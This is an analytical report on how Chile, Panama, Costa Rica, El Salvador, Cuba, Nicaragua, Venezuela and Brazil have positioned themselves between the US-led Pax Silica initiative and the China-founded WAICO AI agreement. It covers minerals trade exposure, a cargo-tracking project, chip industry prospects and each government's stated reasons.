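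Chile's copper and lithium tie it to China. Copper brings in about half of Chile's export revenue, and China buys about 39 per cent of all Chilean exports, the Rio Times reports. China takes 53 per cent of the copper exports and 70 per cent of the lithium, according to *How Chile Can Turn U.S.-China Rivalry into Negotiating Power*, an Americas Quarterly essay by Andrés Villar, a former head of strategic planning at Chile's foreign ministry. Together these figures imply that copper makes up about two thirds of Chile's sales to China (0.50 × 0.53 ÷ 0.39 = 0.68). Two-way trade exceeds 58.7 billion dollars, Reyes Matta (2026) writes in *Chile y China*.

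Suppose that Beijing reacted to Pax Silica by cutting its purchases, and that Chile lost a tenth of its sales to China. Of every 100 dollars that Chile earns from exports, 39 come from China, so it would lose 3.90 dollars, or 3.9 per cent of export revenue. This assumes that Chile finds no other buyers and that prices stay the same. The loss shrinks quickly if other buyers take some of the goods:

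| Assumption | Loss as a share of all exports |
|---|---|
| A tenth of all sales to China lost, nothing resold | 3.9% |
| The same, with half resold elsewhere at the old price | About 2.0% |
| The same, with everything resold at a 10% discount | About 0.4% |
| Only copper sales to China fall by a tenth, nothing resold | About 2.7% |

To offset the worst-case loss, Chile would have to sell about 6.4 per cent more to the rest of the world (3.9 ÷ 61). If exports are worth about 30 per cent of GDP, the direct loss would be a little over 1 per cent of GDP, before any effect on jobs or taxes. That would hurt, but Chile has coped with similar shocks. A fall of about 8 per cent in the copper price would cost it as much (3.9 ÷ 50), and copper often moves by more than that within a year.

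The worst case is also unlikely for copper. If Chinese smelters bought less from Chile, they would need more from other countries, and some of those countries' former customers would then turn to Chile. The main obstacle is China's large share of smelting, which means there are fewer other buyers for unrefined copper. Lithium would probably be harder to redirect because China buys so much of it.

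Villar also argues that Chile and China depend on each other. China needs Chilean minerals, and it processes much of what it buys for sale to third countries such as Japan. He points out that China never stopped buying Australian iron ore during a trade war in 2020. But it did restrict Australian barley, wine and coal, so the precedent is less reassuring for Chilean exporters whose goods China can easily do without. Cherry growers, who sell most of their crop to China, would be an easier target than copper mines.

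### Reactions in Chile and Beijing

Chilean ministers have described the country's relations with the United States and China in slightly different ways. In July the foreign minister, Francisco Pérez Mackenna, said in a television interview that the United States was "probably, from a strategic standpoint, our main partner", but quickly added that this did not mean China was not "a tremendous partner". He had met Rubio days earlier to discuss security and critical minerals. De Grange was more even-handed in September, when he called both countries strategic partners and promised to keep the best possible relations with each. Neither minister proposed selling less to China.

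The opposition does not appear to have made an issue of Pax Silica itself. Criticism of Kast's closeness to Washington has focused more on security. On 28 September Pérez Mackenna was due to face questions in Congress about the Shield of the Americas, a US-led security coalition, and about Argentina. *Chile Grills a Foreign Minister for the First Time* (Cruz, 2026) reports that no Chilean foreign minister had gone through this procedure before.

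The big mining companies do not seem to have taken a public position either. They have little reason to object, since no known term of the Declaration limits whom they may sell to. China's Tianqi Lithium announced in February that it would reduce its 21.9 per cent stake in SQM, Chile's largest lithium company. But *China in Latin America* (Wright-Lee, 2026) explains that Tianqi did so after losing a case in Chile's supreme court over SQM's partnership with the state copper company, Codelco. The announcement came four months before Chile joined Pax Silica. Other Chinese companies were still winning work in Chile that month, including a reservoir worth about 158 million dollars and a contract to build two hospitals.

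China has said little about Chile's minerals policy. Its commerce ministry had not responded publicly to the March statement by the time of the April agreements, according to the Rio Times. Foreign Minister Wang Yi called in March for "third parties" not to interfere in China's relations with Latin America, but he was responding to a regional summit that President Trump had hosted in Florida. China does not appear to have retaliated against Chile for joining Pax Silica, and may see no need to while it still receives Chilean copper and the cable remains formally under review.

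### The four-country minerals declaration

Chile has also looked for partners among its neighbours. Kast made his first foreign trip as president in April, to Buenos Aires, where he offered Chilean "knowledge and logistics" for Argentina's growing mining industry. Chile's own copper output had fallen to a nine-year low as its older deposits declined, according to The Rio Times' *Argentina and Chile Build a Right-Wing Bloc*.

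Chile later signed a joint declaration on strategic minerals with Argentina, Bolivia and Peru in Santiago, according to LatinNews' *In brief* of 1 September (2026). The four governments promised to promote responsible investment and to present the region as "a reliable partner" in the global supply of minerals for the energy transition. Their mining agencies will explore cooperation on regulation, geology and training, and the governments will seek money from multilateral organisations.

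Chile's mining minister, Daniel Mas, called the declaration "the first firm step toward a lasting alliance". He said the energy transition and AI would raise demand for critical minerals by 400 to 600 per cent over the next decade.

As it stands, the declaration complements Pax Silica. More investment and better geological data would help the four countries supply American and allied buyers, but also China. The reported terms include nothing that would pressure buyers, such as a minimum price, a limit on exports or a promise to negotiate together. Chile and Argentina also compete for the same mining investors, which would make a common price hard to maintain.

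The four governments could still strengthen the September declaration with a shared rule that mining companies must process some of their output locally. Villar argues that Chile should use its minerals to obtain technology, local processing and better terms from investors. A shared rule would serve that purpose, and companies would find it harder to avoid than a national rule because they couldn't escape it as easily by moving across the border. But the governments would have to agree to turn away some investment in the meantime, and the declaration was meant to attract investment.

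## Panama, Costa Rica and El Salvador join Pax Silica

Panama, Costa Rica and El Salvador reportedly joined Pax Silica in June 2026. None of them sells minerals on the scale of Chile or Argentina, and Panama's one large copper mine shut in 2023 after mass protests. Panama offers the canal, and Costa Rica offers workers with long experience in the chip industry. El Salvador has neither, but its government is keen to use American AI and places few legal restrictions on it.

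### Panama and the dispute over its ports

About 5 per cent of the world's seaborne trade passes through the Panama Canal, and the United States is its biggest user. Finished chips mostly travel by air because they are light and expensive, so the canal matters more for copper, transformers and the other heavy goods that data centres need. Panama has container ports at both ends of the canal, and until February 2026 a Hong Kong company ran two of them.

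On 29 January, Panama's Supreme Court annulled the contract of that company, Panama Ports Company, which belongs to the conglomerate CK Hutchison. China's office for Hong Kong and Macao affairs called the ruling "absurd" and warned that Panama would pay a heavy political and economic price, Wright-Lee writes. President José Raúl Mulino rejected the threats and said Panama respected the independence of its judges. On 23 February, the authorities seized both ports and forcibly removed the company's employees.

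Beijing had already begun to retaliate. It asked Chinese state firms to freeze talks on new projects in Panama and pressed shipping companies to send cargo through other ports. Chinese customs also indicated that it would inspect Panamanian goods more strictly. Panama Ports Company began an international arbitration case seeking more than $2 billion.

Two days after the seizure, Mulino said that China "need[s] us more than we need them". His claim was reasonable for trade, since Chinese exporters rely on the canal and Panama's economy is based mainly on services. The freeze on new projects could hurt Panama more, because Chinese companies have built much of its recent infrastructure.

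The ports dispute began five months before Panama joined Pax Silica, so China was not punishing Panama for joining. Mulino had already pulled Panama out of the Belt and Road Initiative, China's international infrastructure programme, in February 2025, after President Trump threatened to take back the canal. Because relations with China were already bad, another agreement with Washington added less risk for Panama than for Chile. Beijing responded harshly to the loss of two ports but was silent about Chile's signature, which cost no Chinese company anything.

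### A cargo-tracking project for Panama

The commerce minister, Julio Moltó, and the science secretary, Eduardo Ortega Barría, led Panama's delegation to the June summit. Helberg, the US official who designed Pax Silica, had invited them, according to *Panamá fortalece su estrategia tecnológica en la Cumbre Pax Silica de Washington* (Sánchez, 2026). Panama's membership was official by 26 June. *Panamá oficializa su adhesión a Pax Silica* (Panamá América, 2026) presented membership as a way to attract foreign investment and create specialised jobs. *Panamá se incorpora a Pax Silica para potenciar el desarrollo tecnológico* (Crítica, 2026) listed semiconductors, AI and digital infrastructure among the sectors that stood to benefit.

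Panama's interest in chips is older than Pax Silica. In July 2023 the United States chose it as a partner under a fund created by the CHIPS Act, the American law that subsidises semiconductor production, and agreed to pay for an OECD study of its prospects, according to the International Trade Administration's *Panama*. Panama also issued a decree proposing incentives for chip investors, but the OECD's *Assessment and recommendations* still listed the national strategy that was supposed to follow as "forthcoming". The OECD's *Promoting the Development of the Semiconductor Ecosystem in Panama* praises the country's logistics but finds that it still needs to invest in talent, reliable utilities and a local base of chip suppliers and customers.

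Washington's own plans for Panama concern cargo. They centre on PaxPass, the 50-million-dollar platform that Helberg announced at the summit, as Jewish Insider reported. The U.S. Department of State's *Pax Silica Programming*, the notice inviting bids for the work, sets out how such a system should operate:

1. Software collects customs filings and cargo manifests, along with optional documents such as invoices, and assesses each shipment for risk.
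2. AI models compare X-ray images and photographs with what the shipper has declared, looking for the wrong goods, odd densities or missing items.
3. Shippers whose goods pass can join a register of trusted parties and use a "Fast Lane" through customs in participating countries.
4. A cryptographically signed log records each step from the freight facility to the destination port, so that a buyer can check where the goods have been.

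The notice describes this as an alternative to the insecure logistics platform of "strategic competitors", probably meaning LOGINK, a Chinese state platform that shares data on ships and cargo. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, an article for the think tank ORF America, Bean points out that real-time tracking could also help enforce export controls on AI chips. Panama would then be helping Washington keep advanced chips out of China, which is more sensitive than speeding up container traffic.

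Only American companies, non-profit organisations and universities can apply for the 50 million dollars, so the money will not go to the Panamanian government. The State Department must approve every foreign participant. Panama's customs, tax and port authorities should get the software and training in how to use it. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Questions and Answers* (2026), the same money must also cover a second phase in other countries, during which Panama will continue to benefit. Once the pilot ends, somebody other than the US government is supposed to pay for the system.

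Panama cannot offer Pax Silica members priority in the canal itself. Under a 1977 treaty with the United States, it must keep the canal open to ships of all nations on equal terms. The planned fast lane applies to customs checks, so it would be most useful for goods that change ships or enter a warehouse in Panama. A container that stays on board from Asia to the American east coast would gain much less.

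La Prensa's *Pax Silica* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that the project would start in Panama. Bids had closed on 20 August, and the State Department hoped to begin work on 30 September if the funds were available. Even if work began on time, only about two of the 24 months allowed for it would have passed by early December. Bean found few tangible results from Pax Silica as a whole and called the Panama pilot a highly valuable test of whether its projects can work.

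Pax Silica does not appear to have met organised opposition in Panama. Panamanians who worry about American influence have objected more to an April 2025 memorandum that allowed US troops to train at sites near the canal. The memorandum led to street protests, and a customs project is unlikely to provoke similar ones.

### Costa Rica's chip industry

Costa Rica's experience is in the last stage of chipmaking, in which plants cut silicon wafers already printed with circuits into individual chips, seal each chip in a protective package and test it. The American chipmaker Intel began this work in Costa Rica in the late 1990s, and its plant came to account for about a fifth of the country's goods exports.

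Intel has since closed that operation twice. In 2014 it moved assembly to Asia and cut about 1,500 jobs. It brought assembly and testing back at the start of the 2020s, but in July 2025 it announced that it would move them to its larger plants in Vietnam and Malaysia. Intel then had about 3,400 employees in Costa Rica and expected to keep more than 2,000 of them, mostly in engineering and corporate services. By then, medical devices had long since replaced chips as Costa Rica's main goods export.

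Costa Rica joined Pax Silica less than a year after its largest chip employer decided to stop making chips there. Its ministers presented membership as part of a national strategy to become a significant player in the industry. Foreign Minister Manuel Tovar, who led the negotiations, said it brought the country closer to its "strategic partner", the United States, and would create opportunities for investment and economic security. *País se une a iniciativa para fortalecer desarrollo de tecnologías* (Murillo, 2026) dates the accession to 26 June and also quotes the science and technology minister, Paula Bogantes, who called it international recognition for decades of work on innovation and specialised talent.

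The ministers promised investment and high-quality jobs, but none of the statements that Murillo quotes mentions a company, a sum or a date. Membership might help Costa Rica persuade another firm to employ the engineers and technicians Intel trained. But it does little to help a small plant compete with large ones in Asia, which is the problem Intel's decision exposed. Vietnam, which received some of the work, signed the WAICO agreement in July 2026, but the State Department includes it among the priority countries for its cargo project. A company choosing where to package chips will probably care more about cost and scale than about which of these texts a government has signed.

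Costa Rica's government has made relations with Washington a priority. Laura Fernández became president on 8 May and moved Tovar from the trade ministry to the foreign ministry. She also made Douglas Soto ambassador to the United States while keeping him as one of her vice presidents, explaining that the relationship was at a key moment, according to The Rio Times' *Latin American Pulse for Saturday, May 9, 2026* (2026). Fernández carried over 22 of 39 cabinet posts from her predecessor, Rodrigo Chaves, and Pax Silica continued an existing policy.

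Chaves had taken the more consequential step against Chinese suppliers in August 2023, when he decreed that 5G equipment could come only from companies based in countries that had joined the Budapest Convention, a treaty on cybercrime. China has not joined, so the decree shut out Huawei without naming it. Costa Rica had therefore accepted Washington's idea of a "trusted" supplier more than two years before Pax Silica existed. It still trades with China under a free trade agreement that took effect in 2011.

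The 5G decree also drew more criticism at home than Pax Silica has. Huawei challenged it, and some legislators objected that it would reduce competition. In early 2025 Washington revoked the US visas of several legislators who had opposed the decree, a year before it did the same to Chilean officials over the undersea cable. The 5G network was still in dispute when Costa Rica joined Pax Silica. That same day, the news site CR Hoy reported that the Comptroller General had taken more time to decide appeals over the 5G tender of ICE, the state electricity and telecoms company.

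The most specific American offer to Costa Rica since then has been a possible place in the second phase of the cargo project. The State Department put the country on its priority list but said it would choose beneficiaries only after the first phase in Panama had succeeded. Costa Rica may therefore wait a year or more to find out whether it will benefit.

### El Salvador's announcement and its AI policy

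Milena Mayorga, El Salvador's ambassador in Washington, announced that her country had joined Pax Silica. According to Dinero, a Salvadoran business publication, she called this recognition of the country's progress in digitising public services. Landau, the US deputy secretary of state, said at the ceremony that El Salvador was building a robust technology ecosystem and had proved a reliable partner. The US Embassy welcomed the country as a new member, which makes it more likely that El Salvador signed the Declaration. However, Helberg did not name El Salvador at the summit, and *Argentina, Chile Join US AI-Minerals Bloc Aimed at China* (Silva, 2026) also omits it.

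Mayorga said that El Salvador had been one of the first countries to use AI tools to improve services for citizens, with help from foreign specialists led by Stacy Herbert, who runs the government's Bitcoin office. The claim has some basis. In late 2025 the government launched DoctorSV, a medical app that uses Google's AI, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, announced that it would bring its chatbot Grok to more than 5,000 public schools. Using these services early does not show that they improve health or teaching.

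She also made more ambitious claims, describing El Salvador as a regional leader in data centres, nuclear energy, health, education and Bitcoin-related financial security. The country has no nuclear power station, so she can only have been referring to its plans for nuclear energy. Electricity supply would also limit any large data centre. A 500-megawatt site, the size OpenAI has proposed in Patagonia, would probably use more than half as much electricity at full power as all of El Salvador does now.

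El Salvador is valuable to Washington mainly as a customer and a sympathetic regulator. It passed a law in 2025 to promote AI, so committing to favour growth over strict regulation requires little change. It can also show other developing countries what American AI products do in schools and clinics. In return, President Nayib Bukele's government hopes for investment in technology and other high-value industries. Neither Mayorga nor Landau is reported to have announced a specific investment.

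The months after the announcement brought more meetings than projects:

- In early July, Mayorga and Foreign Minister Alexandra Hill met Landau to discuss relations between the two countries, as Diario La Página's *El Salvador y Estados Unidos fortalecen agenda bilateral* (2026) reported.
- Days later, Vice President Félix Ulloa met representatives of Google. The headline of Diario La Página's *El Salvador y Google establecen acuerdo para continuar desarrollo de la IA* (2026) announced an agreement, but the paper's summary mentions only a meeting to strengthen dialogue.
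- In September, El Salvador presented its plans at an event in Washington on the opportunities of superintelligence, according to Diario La Página's *El Salvador lleva su visión tecnológica a Washington* (2026).

The Salvadoran presidency's *El Salvador traza ruta hacia el futuro con IA* (2026) reports that Ulloa also represented Bukele at the UN's dialogue on AI governance in Geneva. El Salvador evidently did not think joining a US initiative obliged it to stay away from the dialogue, even though Washington objects to working through international bodies.

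El Salvador has also kept its ties with China. It switched diplomatic recognition from Taiwan to Beijing in 2018, and Bukele visited China the next year and secured promises of aid for a national library, a stadium and other public works. The library opened in 2023. In February 2026, a Chinese state company was still building the stadium, which is due to be the largest in Central America. The known agreements with Beijing concern infrastructure more than AI, so they do not compete directly with what Washington is offering.

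Joining Pax Silica does not appear to have met significant domestic opposition in El Salvador. Bukele's party won 54 of the 60 seats in the legislature in 2024, so the remaining deputies have little chance of forcing the kind of debate that Argentina's opposition has sought. The apparent lack of opposition is therefore weak evidence that the public supports the decision.

### Which countries add to the supply chain

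The three countries differ in what other Pax Silica members would lose if they left. If Panama left, ships could still use the canal on the same terms, but the cargo project would lose its pilot country and Washington would lose a source of customs data. Costa Rica's departure would have less effect, at least for now, because Intel's engineers would presumably keep working there and no other member depends on a Costa Rican assembly line. If El Salvador left, the group would lose a supportive government and a showcase for American AI products, but the country is not known to supply anything needed to build them.

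Of the three, Panama has the strongest claim to a real role in the supply chain, although its contribution will depend on whether shippers and customs officials use the new system. Costa Rica has skills that could help it regain a role if a company reopened assembly and testing there. On present evidence, El Salvador's signature is mainly political.

The State Department's cargo project partly supports this ranking. The department has limited the project's activities to countries on a priority list, which puts Panama first and includes Costa Rica but not El Salvador. But the list also omits Argentina and Chile, despite their minerals, so it reflects what Washington wants from one logistics project more than how much it values each member. Pax Silica's membership is also an imperfect guide to a country's importance. Bean notes that critics find it inconsistent because it excludes Canada and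 Mexico, and Mexico assembles many of the AI servers that the United States imports.

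## Cuba, Nicaragua and Venezuela sign the WAICO agreement

Cuba, Nicaragua and Venezuela signed the WAICO agreement on 16 July 2026. Cuba was under heavy American pressure at the time and Nicaragua was increasingly isolated, but Venezuela's government had been cooperating with Washington since January, when US forces captured President Nicolás Maduro.

Nicaragua was a founding signatory, although early press reports were incomplete. SESEC has since published a list of 37 members that marks the eight that joined after the ceremony, and Nicaragua is not among them. The other 29, which signed at the ceremony, are 13 Asian countries (counting China and Russia), ten African, four Latin American and two European.

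### The signatories and their reasons

Mayra Arevich Marín, the communications minister, signed for Cuba (Richard Morales, *Cuba Joins Global AI Cooperation Group Amid Severe Energy Crisis*, 2026). She explained her government's reasons in Shanghai the next day, according to the state news agency Prensa Latina (*Cuba defende na China uma governança multipolar e inclusiva da IA*, 2026). Cuba wants WAICO to close the technology gap between developing and rich countries, respect national sovereignty without restriction and work with existing international forums. Arevich said Cuba was directing its use of AI towards health, education, farming, disaster management and public services.

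Venezuela sent a delegation led by Isabel Iturria, the vice-president responsible for science, technology, education and health. She probably signed the agreement, but the government does not seem to have said so. The science minister, Yván Gil, announced that the delegation firmly supported WAICO, according to *Venezuela participa en Conferencia Mundial de IA en Shanghái* (2026) in the pro-government Caracas newspaper CiudadCCS. He gave general reasons, saying that AI should serve humanity and follow principles of ethics and transparency.

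Nicaragua does not appear to have named its signatory either. One candidate is Ramiro Cruz, its ambassador in Beijing. On 4 December he signed a convention against telecoms fraud and cybercrime sponsored by China's Ministry of Public Security, according to *Nicaragua suscribe en China Convención Internacional contra el Fraude en Telecomunicaciones* (Jonathan Morales, 2026).

A week before the WAICO ceremony, Nicaraguan ambassador Rosalía Bohórquez called for AI governance that respects sovereignty and "technological multipolarity" at the UN's dialogue on AI governance in Geneva. She also called for knowledge transfer and fair access to new technology. Her remarks are the closest thing to an official Nicaraguan explanation for signing. Jonathan Morales (2026) reported them for the pro-government station La Nueva Radio YA in *Nicaragua soliciata IA soberana en foro de la ONU en Suiza*.

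Sovereignty was central to both the Cuban and the Nicaraguan statements, meaning that each government decides how to use AI at home, without conditions set abroad. The United States has sanctioned officials of both governments over human rights, so an AI organisation that promises not to interfere obviously appeals to them.

### Access to American technology and to Pax Silica

American export rules place all three countries in a group subject to a US arms embargo. Under the rules in force at the start of 2026, exporters needed a licence to send the most advanced AI chips to any of them. Their access to American cloud computing, which lets customers rent chips in a distant data centre, differed more:

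| Country | Main US restrictions | Effect on cloud and AI services |
|---|---|---|
| Cuba | A trade embargo dating from the 1960s | Most sales barred, with exceptions for internet communications and some private businesses |
| Nicaragua | Sanctions on particular officials and organisations | Ordinary private customers can generally buy; dealings with the state are riskier |
| Venezuela | Sanctions on the government and state companies, partly relaxed since January | Private customers have more access than the state, though some companies stay away |

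Companies often avoid a sanctioned country even where the law would allow a sale, because the market is small and a mistake could be expensive. In such cases, it can be easier for the country to buy from China than from the United States.

Cuba could not realistically have joined Pax Silica, a group meant for trusted partners, unless the United States reversed its policy. The United States designates Cuba a state sponsor of terrorism, and the US Treasury sanctioned Arevich personally on 18 May, two months before she signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai.

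Nicaragua's chances were hardly better. In July, LatinNews' *NICARAGUA* (2026) described the country as increasingly isolated after the American operation in Venezuela and the pressure on Cuba. But Nicaragua still has a free trade agreement with the United States, its largest export market, so it had more to lose from a complete break than Cuba did.

An invitation to Venezuela would have been more plausible, since Pax Silica covers energy and Washington wanted to revive the country's oil industry, but there is no public sign that Washington offered one. Signing the WAICO agreement would not necessarily rule one out, because Kazakhstan has signed both texts.

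### Cuba's power shortages

Richard Morales reported that on the day Arevich signed, Cuba's power stations could supply 990 megawatts at peak, 2,240 megawatts short of demand. These figures imply demand of 3,230 megawatts, of which the country could meet less than a third. Morales is hostile to the government, but Cuba's state electricity company also publishes daily figures on the shortfall.

Cuba's whole grid had failed two days earlier, for the fifth time in 2026. Havana had power cuts of more than 20 hours a day that month, and nine of the country's sixteen thermal generating units were out of service. A lack of fuel is part of the cause. Venezuela was Cuba's main foreign oil supplier for years, but after Maduro's capture President Trump said no more would be sent.

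These shortages rule out a large data centre. A 500-megawatt site like the one OpenAI has proposed in Patagonia would take half of the power Cuba had available at peak on 16 July. Using a model that runs in another country needs far less electricity, but the user's device, the local network and the mobile mast must all have power. Masts usually have batteries that last a few hours, which is little help in a 20-hour cut. Small models that run on a laptop are more practical, especially in a hospital or university with its own generator or solar panels.

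Cuba had begun to organise its AI work before WAICO existed. In November 2025 it set up a national AI consortium with 22 members, including the state telecoms company ETECSA, whose network relies heavily on Chinese equipment. It had also agreed to open a joint AI laboratory with Russia.

The University of Pinar del Río then signed an agreement with Shanghai Loop AI, a Chinese company that runs data centres, according to CiberCuba's *Agreement signed between the University of Pinar del Río* (2026). The university hopes to strengthen its teaching staff and doctoral programmes. This is realistic despite Cuba's electricity shortage, because people can study abroad or prepare for a time when the grid is more reliable.

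China has also rescheduled Cuban debts and supplied equipment for many of the island's new solar parks. For now, the parks will probably help AI in Cuba more than WAICO can, though without large batteries they cannot help meet peak electricity demand in the evening.

### Nicaragua's Chinese networks

Nicaragua switched diplomatic recognition from Taiwan to Beijing in 2021 and has since given Chinese companies a large role in its digital infrastructure. Huawei and the government agreed on a plan for digital transformation and 5G in November 2023, according to Centroamérica 360, a news site critical of the government. The telecoms regulator, Telcor, whose director, Nahima Díaz, is under sanctions, had already reserved frequencies for 5G.

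Prensa Latina (2025) reported that Chinese finance is also meant to pay for a 4G and 5G network that would make Enatrel, the state electricity company, the country's third-largest mobile operator. In September 2025, a Chinese company won the contract to modernise the customs computer systems, according to La Prensa's *Ortega hands over Nicaragua’s customs IT systems to a Chinese company* (2025). Replacing such systems is slow and expensive, so these contracts tie Nicaragua to Chinese suppliers more firmly than the WAICO signature does.

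Nicaragua's economic return has been poor so far. *The China Mirage*, an investigation by the independent Central American outlet Divergentes, reports that Nicaragua has signed agreements worth more than a billion dollars with Chinese companies for projects that have not materialised or lack transparency. Nicaragua also imports fifteen dollars of goods from China for every dollar it exports there.

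Even so, its government made practical requests shortly before the ceremony. On 3 July, Cruz told a digital economy forum in Beijing that Nicaragua wanted more cooperation in telecoms, digital government, online education, cybersecurity and farming. He also invited Chinese companies to invest and to use the country as a base for reaching other markets in the Americas (Jonathan Morales, 2026, *Nicaragua busca inversiones tecnológicas en foro de Beijing*). His requests were much more specific than Bohórquez's speech in Geneva, but he was addressing Chinese companies and officials, and Nicaragua could pursue all of them without joining WAICO.

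### Venezuela's government and its terms with Washington

Delcy Rodríguez, formerly Maduro's vice-president, governed Venezuela when it signed the agreement. Michigan Public (2026) reported that after the American attack on Caracas on 3 January, Trump said the United States would "run" the country until a transition and described Rodríguez as "essentially willing to do what we think is necessary". Venezuela's Supreme Court confirmed that it had sworn her in as acting president.

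Rodríguez's position was uncertain in July. Her 180-day interim mandate was due to expire on 3 July, and nobody had made clear what would follow, according to MercoPress' *Six months after Maduro's capture, Rodríguez's interim mandate expires after the quake* (2026). Two earthquakes on 24 June had also killed more than 2,500 people. But Rodríguez stayed in office, and CNN still called her acting president on 8 July (Torres, 2026, *Venezuela’s acting president is facing her worst crisis yet*). Her government signed the WAICO agreement thirteen days after the mandate was due to expire.

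The Trump administration had earlier demanded that Venezuela immediately cut ties and end intelligence cooperation with countries including China and Russia, according to the Atlantic Council's *Delcy Rodríguez's untenable balancing act*. Trump threatened that Rodríguez would fare worse than Maduro if she did not do "what's right". Taken literally, the demand to cut ties would rule out joining WAICO, which China founded and hosts.

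In practice Washington seems to have applied the demand more loosely. Trump said in January that China could continue to buy Venezuelan oil, so he did not insist on a complete break. Rodríguez reaffirmed diplomacy with the United States on the day of the WAICO ceremony, according to the state news agency AVN (Villanueva, 2026, *Presidenta Rodríguez ratifica la vía diplomática con EE.UU*). Two weeks later she received a high-level American delegation, according to Venezuelan state radio (De La Cruz, 2026, *President Delcy Rodríguez held meeting with high-level delegation from the U.S*). The United States is not known to have objected publicly to the signature.

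The signature thus contradicted Washington's January demands but apparently not what it was enforcing by July. American officials may have tolerated the signature because WAICO gives China no base, oil field or intelligence. They may also have paid little attention to the signing during the earthquake recovery.

The Atlantic Council had argued that Rodríguez could not keep up her "double game" indefinitely, because she needed to satisfy Trump without splitting the movement that Hugo Chávez founded. Joining WAICO might have reassured her more anti-American supporters while giving up little. If so, the government gave it surprisingly little publicity. The state-owned radio network YVKE Mundial ran Xinhua's account of the ceremony (Alfonzo, 2026, *Firman acuerdo de establecimiento de la Organización Mundial de Cooperación*) without mentioning that Venezuela had signed.

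Rodríguez also inherited many ties with China that she could not easily end. China lent Venezuela roughly 60 billion dollars from 2007 onwards, much of it repayable in oil. The Chinese company ZTE helped build the database behind the "fatherland card", an identity card that Venezuelans use to receive state benefits. Wright-Lee notes that Venezuela also hosts at least one of the Chinese-linked space facilities that a US congressional committee considers capable of military use.

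Venezuela and Nicaragua have also taken part in AI initiatives outside WAICO. In November, after Venezuela signed the WAICO agreement, its deputy science minister led a delegation that signed the Madrid Declaration on AI, as Flores (2026) reported for state radio in *Venezuela suscribe en Madrid la Declaración de Madrid sobre1*. Nicaragua took part in an Ibero-American ministerial meeting on AI the same week, according to Jonathan Morales (2026) in *Nicaragua participa en Primera Reunión Ministerial Iberoamericana de Transformación Digital*.

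### What WAICO could supply

Training is the most likely benefit. SESEC lists it among WAICO's priorities, along with a platform for matching countries' needs with suppliers. Xi promised 5,000 training places by 2031, but these are for developing countries in general. An equal split among the 134 members of the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, would give each country about 37 places, or seven or eight a year. That could help a university department or a small government agency, but is too few to transform a workforce.

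WAICO could also help members adapt AI models to local needs. Chinese companies already publish open models that anybody can download, so members would mainly need technical support and somewhere to run them. Using computing power in a Chinese data centre would especially help Cuba, because it would avoid much of the electricity problem. However, WAICO's published priorities don't include free or subsidised computing power, and American export controls limit China's own supply of advanced chips.

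WAICO does not appear to have delivered any training, models or computing power to the three countries by early December 2026. It was still being set up in November, and the Chinese projects under way in Cuba and Nicaragua come from separate agreements.

### Were the signatures a foregone conclusion?

Cuba and Nicaragua were predictable signatories. Both governments were on bad terms with Washington, already used Chinese technology and had no prospect of joining Pax Silica. Nicaragua had joined the Group of Friends of Global Governance in April, and China organised an AI seminar in Geneva on the group's behalf in July. Joining WAICO required no change of policy and created few obligations before ratification.

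Not every country with poor relations with the United States was a founding signatory. Iran signed only at the end of July, and North Korea is not on SESEC's list. Cuba's and Nicaragua's decisions to sign were predictable, but they may also have had a practical motive. Both countries had uses for Chinese help, and a seat in a new organisation might give them some influence over which projects it supports. The evidence for this motive is still modest, because their most specific requests and agreements were with Chinese companies and did not depend on WAICO.

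Venezuela's decision was harder to predict. Signing would have been routine under Maduro, but Rodríguez had to consider an American demand and had good reason to avoid provoking Trump. She may have continued an inherited policy that nobody in Washington asked her to drop. Ratification would show her intentions more clearly, because it would require a second decision and normally a vote in the National Assembly.

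## Brazil signs the WAICO agreement

Brazil signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, the same day as Cuba, Nicaragua and Venezuela. Of the four, only Brazil is not under a US arms embargo, and it buys most of its cloud computing from American companies. It is also Latin America's largest economy, so the United States and China have more to gain from its cooperation than from that of the other three.

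### The signature and the official reasons

Esther Dweck, the minister for management and innovation in public services, represented Brazil at the ceremony. A photograph in Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) shows her there with China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, so she presumably signed for Brazil.

Dweck's ministry is responsible for the federal government's digital services, and she was already concerned about who supplies them. At a literary festival in Paraty on 31 July 2025, she warned of the country's vulnerability, and the government planned to reduce its dependence on foreign cloud services, according to GEDES (2025), a research group at São Paulo State University that summarises press coverage of Brazilian foreign policy. The day before, President Trump had ordered higher tariffs on Brazil, and the US Treasury had sanctioned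 Alexandre de Moraes, a Brazilian Supreme Court judge. This open dispute with Washington gave the government good reason to worry about keeping its data with American companies.

The foreign ministry, known as Itamaraty, gave more general reasons for joining WAICO. Farinelli (2026), in *Brasil adere iniciativa da China para regulação da Inteligência Artificial*, quotes its note, which says the organisation wants AI to be beneficial, safe, ethical, trustworthy and centred on people. TeleSíntese's *Brasil participa da fundação de organização internacional WAICO* (2026) has a fuller version of what the government expects WAICO to do:

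- match members that need AI technology with members that can supply it;
- support training, and help governments coordinate their national strategies;
- encourage joint research, including open-source projects;
- work with other international bodies, especially the United Nations.

None of these reasons refers to the rivalry between China and the United States. When the government does discuss the rivalry, it says Brazil must not depend on any model, Chinese or Western, León (2026) reported in *Waico e Pax Silica* for the state news agency Agência Brasil. The government also says it will talk to every initiative that could help Brazil achieve "digital sovereignty", roughly control over its own data and computing infrastructure. Silva (2026), in *Brazil Joins China-Led AI Body WAICO as US Stays Out*, called the signature a hedge, but the government does not use that word.

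### Amorim's argument about bystanders

A month before the ceremony, Celso Amorim explained the thinking behind this position at a security conference in Rio de Janeiro. Amorim, President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's chief foreign policy adviser and a former foreign and defence minister, said that neither Latin America nor Europe was leading the AI race, which had only "two poles, the United States and China". The Star reported the speech in *Latin America and Europe are bystanders in the US-China AI race*.

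Amorim argued that falling behind has political consequences because technology multiplies power and is never neutral. He wanted Brazil to draw capital and technology from both powers rather than choose a side, and to use BRICS to maintain that balance. He also called Europe a natural ally on AI regulation and ethics.

On rare earths, he said that economic and strategic factors both matter, but "in the end, the strategic must prevail over the economic". By that standard, Brazil might reject the highest bid for a mine if the buyer would leave the country with too little control.

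The claim about bystanders is mostly right for model development, because nearly all the companies that build the most advanced AI models are American or Chinese. It is less accurate for the supply chain. A Dutch company is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Brazil has some of the world's largest mineral reserves. Europe and Latin America cannot determine how fast AI advances, but both have things the United States and China need.

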